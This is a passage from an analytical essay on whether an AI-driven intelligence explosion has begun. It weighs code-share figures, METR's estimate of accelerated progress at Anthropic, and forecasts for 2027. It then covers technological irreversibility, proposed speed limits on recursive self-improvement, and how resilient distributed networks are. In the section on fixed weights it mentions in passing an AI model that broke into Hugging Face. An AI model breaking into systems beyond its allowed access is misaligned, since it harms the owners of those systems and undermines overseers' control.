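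Thresholds for an intelligence explosion based on pace can be met without the successive gains that Good's argument requires, where the second system brings a further gain and the third another. Suppose AI cuts the time between generations of models from twelve months to six, and then never helps any more than that. Anthropic's threshold would be met from then on, but progress would only be a faster exponential. A company could also miss the threshold while an explosion was starting, if AI sped up its progress by a factor of only 1.3 but that factor was rising every month.

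OpenAI's superhuman research agent comes closest to the machine in Good's 1965 argument. The pace thresholds are closer to his 1962 note, where "explosive" meant progress far faster than any science had seen. He probably didn't mean a doubling of the previous pace. An advantage of the pace thresholds is that people can check them before the event is over.

### Code, output and what staff believe

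By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer at the company was also adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

Claude's real share of the code is probably higher than 80 per cent. If it were exactly 80 per cent, then with output up eightfold, the code not written by Claude would still amount to 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. That would be odd, since some of Anthropic's staff say they no longer write code at all. Anthropic also suggests the share is higher, noting that its method misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as if they were not Claude's.

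Even a larger share wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic concedes that an eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the increase in useful work, and reviewing the code has become a bottleneck. Some of the output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed for it shouldn't be counted as time saved. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years.

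Staff estimates avoid the problem of counting lines of code but rely on people's impressions. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In a later METR trial, AI made programmers 4 to 20 per cent faster, according to an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes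 bar them from using it.

The trials don't rule out a fourfold gain at Anthropic, whose staff had a better model and far more computing power to run it on. But they show that sincere programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR (2026) raised related objections to an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the level of risk.

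AI models have improved rapidly on tests of particular research skills, though each test leaves out something different. Anthropic gives each new model a small program that trains an AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

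In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

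Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which is harder. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement is informative, but the 64 per cent overstates how well the model compares with researchers, because the test used only moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the newer model would win about 42 per cent of the time overall.

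OpenAI's figures from the same period look less impressive. In March 2026, Transformer reported that the company's best model could solve 8 per cent of a set of real bottlenecks from its own research and engineering. OpenAI aimed to have AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

### Whether the models are improving faster

Most of these figures measure how much AI helps with parts of the work. If that help speeds up research overall, new models should be improving faster, and METR looked directly for this at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that an AI company's research has sped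 up.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

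METR thinks faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

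The conclusion also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only released models, one can argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. That argument no longer works when unreleased models are included. This kind of index also has no natural unit, so a point gained in 2026 may not represent the same improvement as a point gained in 2024.

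Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on the most important point, that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR took no payment for the work, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

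### From twice the pace to a forecast for 2027

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's reasoning has three steps, to which some simple numbers can be added:

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, requires three units from software. Software research must go three times as fast.
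2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power keeps to its old trend, the effect of labour is its square root, so the labour must be nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough estimate is ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain in productivity, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure for overall progress. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software research must be 1.8 times as fast and labour 3.2 times as productive, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's figure would then be a large overestimate, which is quite believable given the METR trials.

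METR's estimate also led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

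The calculation starts with METR's doubling and its guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. Eighty per cent of the way from 1 to 2 is 1.8 on an ordinary scale and 1.74 on a logarithmic one, and Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. They then estimate the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
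| Extending the recent growth in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely on much the same evidence from Anthropic, so if its figures are misleading, several of the dates are wrong. Replacing METR's figure of 2 with its figure of 1.4 for all developers would reduce the part due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3.

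The earliest date also depends on a model that had just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, even the version used by the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Lifland and colleagues kept the few simulations that matched the new estimate and discarded the rest. This is reasonable if the model is sound and events took an unlikely course, but if the model was wrong about how research works, the remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

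The trend in the speed-up matters more than its size for judging whether an explosion has begun. As one check, Lifland and colleagues added the assumption that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would fit either the early part of an explosion or a single large improvement in programming agents that staff were learning to use. Two estimates are too few to distinguish these explanations, but several more, made in the same way and on the same scale, could.

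### Models that cannot change while they run

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney make a different objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), arguing that today's AI is the wrong kind of technology to cause an explosion. Developers fix a language model's weights before anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a smarter model, people have to start another training run with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

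The description is accurate, but Good's loop requires better successors, and a model can help build one without changing itself. While its own weights stay fixed, it could write the training code and prepare the data for the next model, which could then do the same job better. Good assumed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine without changing their own brains. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself, but it must have meant that early versions helped engineers finish later ones, which is the same process on a small scale.

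Because a model's weights are fixed, each improvement has to wait for a training run. This lengthens the generation time, which would slow an explosion but not prevent one.

Riemer and Peter have a better argument, which is that people initiate every one of these improvements. Initiation alone matters little, since a person who approved each new generation in an afternoon would barely slow the process. But people at the companies also still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, as Axios notes. The useful measurement would be how many hours of expert human work each generation needs for a given gain. If that number fell towards zero while the gains stayed large, it would not matter that the weights were fixed.

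### Mathematical proofs and superintelligence

Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could surpass human intelligence in general, because they see no single scale on which to rank the two. Humans learn with living bodies and have needs, and an AI that drafts contracts better than nearly everyone may fail at something any child can do.

This objection is strong against ranking humans and machines with one number, but weaker against a definition that lists tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and one can check each task separately without assuming that they all measure a common quantity.

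In mathematics, AI had reached part of that standard by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Genewein and colleagues list another AI result, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem. Generations of experts had tried and failed to solve some problems of this kind, so on these tasks AI outperformed whole communities, not only individuals. The proofs are also evidence that AI does more than repeat what people have written.

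AI had superhuman ability in some fields but not in "nearly all" of them, so superintelligence in the full sense had not arrived. Famous open problems in mathematics are unusually convenient research tasks, because mathematicians have already decided that they matter and stated exactly what would count as a solution, and a proof is much easier to check than to find. Much intellectual work has neither advantage. Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in mid-2026 in how well Claude chose goals, and on TASTE, the test of research judgement, the best model did barely better than chance.

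An intelligence explosion may not require superhuman ability in every field. Good's argument depends on one intellectual activity, the design of machines, so a system that was superhuman at AI research but very poor at law or comedy could still start an explosion. Conversely, a system might prove every theorem it was given and still be unable to train a better model. Mathematical proofs by AI systems are therefore better evidence about superintelligence than about an explosion, except to the extent that AI research turns out to consist of problems with checkable answers.

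### What surveys asked researchers

Surveys cover a wider group, but those that mention an intelligence explosion ask whether one could happen under certain conditions, not whether one has begun. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked to judge the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly over half of those asked gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

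A smaller survey in 2025 found much wider agreement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts thought an intelligence explosion could follow once AI research was automated, and that 20 considered the risk "severe and urgent". The two results don't show that opinion changed, because saying an explosion could follow is a far weaker claim than giving a tenfold acceleration an even chance. Someone who put the probability of an explosion at 5 per cent could agree that one could follow. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of the field, the share of the field who agree could be from about 74 to 99 per cent.

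Both surveys also predate the records from 2026, and neither included a question about whether an explosion had begun. Respondents judged what would happen if AI did the research, at a time when people still did nearly all of it.

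## Irreversibility: technologies lost, abandoned and rebuilt

If AI companies are close to an intelligence explosion, it matters whether anyone could stop or undo one. Several writers believe that nobody could, and some make irreversibility part of what a singularity is. They may mean any of four things:

1. Nobody can withdraw the device once it is in use.
2. Nobody can make the world lose the knowledge of how to build it.
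3. Nobody can undo its effects.
4. Nobody can stop the process that leads to it.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Production has almost ended, but any chemist can still look up how to make them. The ozone layer is recovering from the damage these gases caused, but this will take decades.

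Lara and colleagues wrote of "deep and irreversible implications" and Eden of a point of no return, both meaning that the effects could not be undone. Vinge argued in his 1993 paper that the process could not be stopped. He thought progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because automation gives such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. The essayist in Bitcoin Magazine made both claims, and added that a dismantled internet would probably re-emerge because people would still know how it worked.

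The claim about re-emergence is the easiest to test, because people have tried to rebuild technologies they had given up.

### Unwritten skill in bomb design

Knowing how something works may not be enough to build it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents, from tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a bicycle upright, has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be.

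In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed weapons designers and studied how the bomb had spread between countries to find out how much of weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. The designers used computer programs that only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they needed judgement, built up over years of tests, to decide when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than copy it.

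The first designers also underestimated the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists hadn't expected.

The spread of the atomic bomb is harder to interpret. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a description of the American design, and British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, yet after the war the Soviet Union took about four years to test a bomb and Britain about seven. Tacit knowledge may explain part of the delay, but both countries also had to produce plutonium, which takes years however skilled the designers are.

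An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that the basic design of a nuclear weapon is easy to recover. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to build the weapon, which was the work that had required most of the people at Los Alamos.

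Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* presents two views that seem opposed. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the world can't erase its knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, while an analyst named Ford warned that a country may find it very hard to relearn weapons design after a long absence. Both may be right, because libraries preserve the principles but the skill depends on people who practise it.

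### Fogbank

The United States had this trouble with a single material, code-named Fogbank, which is used in some American nuclear warheads and whose composition is still secret. The main account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was responsible for the warheads.

| Date | Event |
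|---|---|
| 1980s | Staff make Fogbank but keep few records of the process |
| 1990s | Production ends, and the government dismantles everything except a small pilot plant |
| 2000 | NNSA needs Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead; almost all the experienced staff have left |
| March 2005 | A new plant should open, but opens about a year late |
| March 2007 | NNSA finds problems in the final batches and starts an emergency effort called "Code Blue" |
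| September 2007 | NNSA misses its date for the first refurbished warhead |
| September 2008 | NNSA completes the warhead |

The failure added $69 million to the programme's costs: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby. NNSA had considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea because it was confident that it could make Fogbank, having done so before. GAO points out that NNSA had itself warned against such reasoning in its review of an earlier warhead programme.

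NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had closed the old plant on purpose, that retirements had only complicated the restart, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center also argued that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. This argument has some merit, since the new plant opened about a year late and the warhead was also a year late. But even a well-managed programme would have had to relearn the process, which is why NNSA had planned two years of trial production.

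NNSA's staff used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank, but the result still didn't work, according to a Los Alamos journal quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes the journal's explanation, which was a missing impurity. The original material had depended on that impurity, and modern cleaning methods removed the substance that produced it, as Historic Mysteries explains. The first makers apparently didn't know the impurity mattered, so better records or longer interviews with retired staff might not have helped.

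Making Fogbank again took about eight years, a surviving pilot plant and a government determined to have it. The knowledge needed to rebuild the internet is much safer, because its technical standards are public and huge numbers of engineers work with them every day. But rebuilding it would also require chips, and making advanced chips depends on a great deal of unwritten skill at a few companies.

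Bitcoin is a special case because knowledge could restore the system but not people's holdings. Anyone with the program could start a new network with the same rules, but if every copy of the old record had vanished, nobody could prove who had owned what, and the new currency would have different owners.

### Skills that fade in small populations

Few people made Fogbank, and small numbers may be enough to explain why skills disappear. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how this could have happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older sites there, but not in sites from roughly the last 3,000 years.

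In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most of them do worse, by a typical amount α. The results vary, with a spread β, so a few learners do better than their teacher through luck or insight. In a group of N people, the average change in skill per generation is:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the benefit of having many learners, since the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of ten. Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β is the ratio of the typical loss to the spread. A fairly simple skill with a ratio of five needs 84 people. A harder one with a ratio of seven needs about 620, and one with a ratio of nine needs about 4,600. Tasmania probably had around 4,000 inhabitants, so on these figures the Tasmanians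 would have kept the first two skills and slowly lost the third.

The ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured α and β for bone tools. Critics also doubt that anything went wrong in Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment and how they get food than on their population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complex tools was weak, and questioned the assumption that people copy the best person available. On this view, the Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food was a better use of their effort. They refused fish from James Cook's crew in 1777, which suggests a choice or a taboo, but they also threw away the crew's bread, so the refusal may not have been specific to fish.

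A clearer case is an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland that lost many of its older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and taught them again. The group started using the tools again, so it had evidently wanted them all along.

Writing weakens Henrich's mechanism, since a reader can learn from an expert who died long ago, but Fogbank shows that skills can still be lost this way. The risk depends on how many people practise the particular skill, which may be only a few dozen in a world of eight billion.

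### Whether tools ever disappear

The losses in Tasmania and Greenland were local, because people elsewhere kept fishing and building kayaks. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2010 that tools hardly ever disappear worldwide. He looked up farm tools from a mail-order catalogue of the 1890s and found that someone still made every one. Robert Krulwich, a science reporter at the American broadcaster NPR, thought this must be wrong and tried to refute it with carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars and stone-age hammers, but all of them were still being made.

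A better counterexample is Greek fire, the burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies. The Byzantines kept the recipe secret, and nobody today knows it. Kelly's defenders can answer that napalm does the same job. Whether a technology has disappeared therefore depends on how narrowly one defines it, and by the narrowest definition Fogbank was extinct for over a decade.

Kelly's method also misses technologies that left no trace. In 1901 divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon, from a Greek shipwreck. As far as historians know, nobody made anything comparably complex for more than a thousand years after it was built. Without that wreck, nobody would have thought to list the device among lost tools, and a catalogue from the 1890s could not have included it.

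Kelly is probably right about most tools of the industrial age, which manufacturers described in print and sold by the million. But a technology can survive in his sense while hardly mattering. Hobbyists still chip flint arrowheads, but the craft no longer has the role it had in the Stone Age. Similarly, a few enthusiasts running old computers could preserve the internet's technology without restoring its place in people's lives.

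### Choosing not to build

People can also abandon a technology they still know how to make. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that "crappy ideas don't have to be forgotten in order to be abandoned." In the late 1950s and early 1960s, physicists including Freeman Dyson worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Edward Teller wanted to dig harbours with hydrogen bombs. The plans still exist, but nobody has carried them out.

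These ideas were easy to abandon because few people would have gained from them. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because governments value them highly. The United States ended underground testing in 1992, which according to GAO suspended the development of weapons with new, untested designs. It could stop developing new designs and still keep thousands of existing warheads only because the first and fourth senses of irreversibility are separate.

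Advocates of disarmament have the opposite worry, that a country could reverse its decision too easily. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that a lasting withdrawal requires dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including materials, institutions and tacit skill, and changing what the weapons mean to people. On this view, how easily a country can return to a technology depends partly on what people do with the organisations around it. For example, a government that closes a plant but keeps its engineers together can resume production more easily.

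### Lock-in

Sometimes people could switch to another technology but find it too expensive, which economists call lock-in. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists learned the layout that offices used, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, but nobody wanted to switch alone.

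Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that Dvorak's layout may never have been much better than QWERTY. The best-known trial in its favour was poorly designed, and Dvorak may have been involved in running it. In a more careful government study in the 1950s, typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than typists given more practice on QWERTY. If Liebowitz and Margolis were right, people kept QWERTY because switching wasn't worth the trouble, and the case is weak evidence that people can get trapped with a bad technology.

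David's mechanism is still possible even if he chose a poor example. It is a coordination problem, in which each person would gladly change if the others did. This kind of lock-in makes a technology persistent but not irreversible, because an agreement or a law can sometimes end it. Sweden, for example, switched from driving on the left to the right overnight in 1967.

### Whether AI development can be slowed

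Employees of AI companies describe a similar problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. Signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They see a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole field don't yet exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

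This is a weaker position than that of Vinge, who thought competition would defeat any ban. The signatories see competition as the obstacle that an agreement would have to overcome. Their statement is evidence of what people inside the companies fear and want, but not of whether such an agreement would work.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) goes further and outlines a law. Amodei considers a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to slow down. One of his five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put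 ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In the terms of Ord's theorem, such a rule would set a minimum generation time. The table gives the largest number of generations that would fit into a year if developers had to build each model and then wait before it could help with its successor:

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
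| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When a model takes three months to build, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by less than half. If AI shortened the building time to a day, the same wait would reduce the number from 365 to six. The rule would therefore have the most effect when the loop has become very fast, which is the situation it is meant to prevent.

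Any minimum generation time would rule out singular growth, but physical delays probably do that anyway. In practice, it would give people time to examine each model before it helped design another. It would not limit how much each generation could improve. If ability doubled with every generation, six generations in a year would still multiply it 64-fold.

A company could also get around the rule by continuing to use the previous model for research during the wait, releasing a large improvement in several steps, each too small to trigger a wait, or improving the software around a model without training a new one. A workable law would have to define "significantly more capable" carefully.

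Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff can still use it (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

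So a leading company can choose to slow down by some weeks. That it waited 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90 suggests a limit to how long it will wait alone. If one company waited 75 days after each model while its competitors didn't, it would lose five months over two generations, which could be its entire lead. The Straits Times likewise attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

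A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants it to be a minimum standard that states could exceed. But Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days per model could use up that lead within a few generations unless China adopted a similar rule. Vinge's prediction about competition is therefore still plausible, though nobody has tested it with a serious attempt at coordination.

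### Irreversibility as a criterion

Irreversibility is not enough to make something a singularity, as the example of the dodo showed. Ordinary inventions such as the zip fastener are irreversible too, at least in the sense that nobody could make the world forget them.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require irreversibility either. Suppose a company's AI systems designed better and better successors for a month, and then the staff shut them down and deleted every copy. An intelligence explosion would still have taken place, even if it left few lasting effects. A technological singularity does require lasting effects, because it is by definition a turning point after which human affairs could not go on as before. Since irreversibility is already part of that definition, it gives no extra help in deciding which technologies qualify.

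"Irreversible" is also vague without a stated cost and period. NNSA took eight years to reverse the loss of Fogbank, and the ozone layer needs several decades to recover. A change that people could undo in 200 years at enormous expense would be irreversible for anyone alive today.

Irreversibility is more useful for judging how much is at stake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why by imagining the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

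MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a similar acceleration, with many hard-to-reverse decisions made in a short time, such as who controls superintelligence, what rights digital minds have, and who owns resources in space. Institutions usually learn by trial and error, but fast progress gives them less time to do so, and they can't correct mistakes in irreversible decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help a great deal with such decisions, but some of the decisions will come before any AI is wise and well-behaved enough to rely on. For instance, an agreement to share power may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion, presumably because people are readier to promise a share while they don't yet know who will end up with the power.

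## Indestructibility: failures, attacks and shutdowns of distributed systems

The Bitcoin Magazine essay goes further than saying that people would rebuild the internet or Bitcoin. It takes "the indestructibility of distributed systems" as given and says that in theory no existential risk, natural or man-made, really threatens a technological singularity. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to run the power stations. It is worth testing the more modest claim that a system spread over enough computers can survive any failure or attack that is at all likely.

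That depends on what has to survive. It could be:

- the machines, meaning the computers, cables and power supplies
- the service, meaning that people can actually send a message or make a payment
- the rules, such as Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins
- people's trust in the system and their use of it

A distributed system can survive in some respects and fail in others. A government can cut off a country's internet service without damaging any machines. Many abandoned cryptocurrencies still have working software and unchanged rules, but hardly anyone wants the coins.

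### What extra copies protect against

Suppose a company keeps a file on n computers, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail that day is p^n. With p at 1 per cent, three computers fail together on one day in a million.

But copies often share a weakness, such as a bug in the software they all run. If a shared fault occurs with probability q, the formula becomes:

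P(all fail) = q + (1 − q)p^n

If q is 0.1 per cent, three copies fail together on about one day in 1,000. Ten copies fail together almost as often, because adding copies cannot bring the probability that all of them fail together below q.

Spreading a system over many computers protects it well from fires, broken disks and local power cuts. It protects less well against a deliberate attack, because an attacker chooses which machines to hit, and it does little against a shared bug or a government that can give orders to every operator.

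### Networks with hubs

The physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), measured how much that choice matters. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed links at random, so most nodes had a similar number. In the other, each new node tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few highly connected hubs. They then removed nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes.

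| | Links placed at random | A few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5% of nodes at random | Paths get somewhat longer | Paths stay the same |
| Loss of the 5% with the most links | About the same as a random loss | Paths double in length |
| Share of best-connected nodes an attacker must remove to break up the network | 28% | 18% |

A random failure in the second network will probably hit a node with few links and barely affect the others, but an attacker would target the hubs.

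Albert and colleagues found the same pattern on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random, about 155, had no effect on path lengths, but removing the 155 with the most links more than tripled them. Removing about 3 per cent of the nodes, again those with the most links, broke up the network.

Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of this theory. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues questioned even the claim that these networks tolerate random losses. They deleted each node with a probability of one half in a network with roughly the internet's reported pattern of links, and only about a quarter of the surviving nodes stayed connected to one another. This is a fair correction to the theory, but ordinary random failures would not disable half of the internet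 at once.

A more serious problem is that each node on the map stood for a whole network run by a single organisation, such as an internet provider. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* asks what it would mean to "attack and disable" a company like Sprintlink on a map of business relationships, since such a company has equipment in many cities and no single explosion could remove it. But a software error can disable a provider's whole network. In July 2022, a faulty update at Rogers, one of Canada's largest providers, cut off millions of customers for most of a day.

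Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), looked at routers, the machines that pass data along. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Providers put routers with a few fast connections in the core of the network and routers with many slow ones at the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices. Losing a router at the edge affects only its own neighbourhood. The backbone of Abilene, an American academic network, linked 11 cities in a sparse mesh with no hubs.

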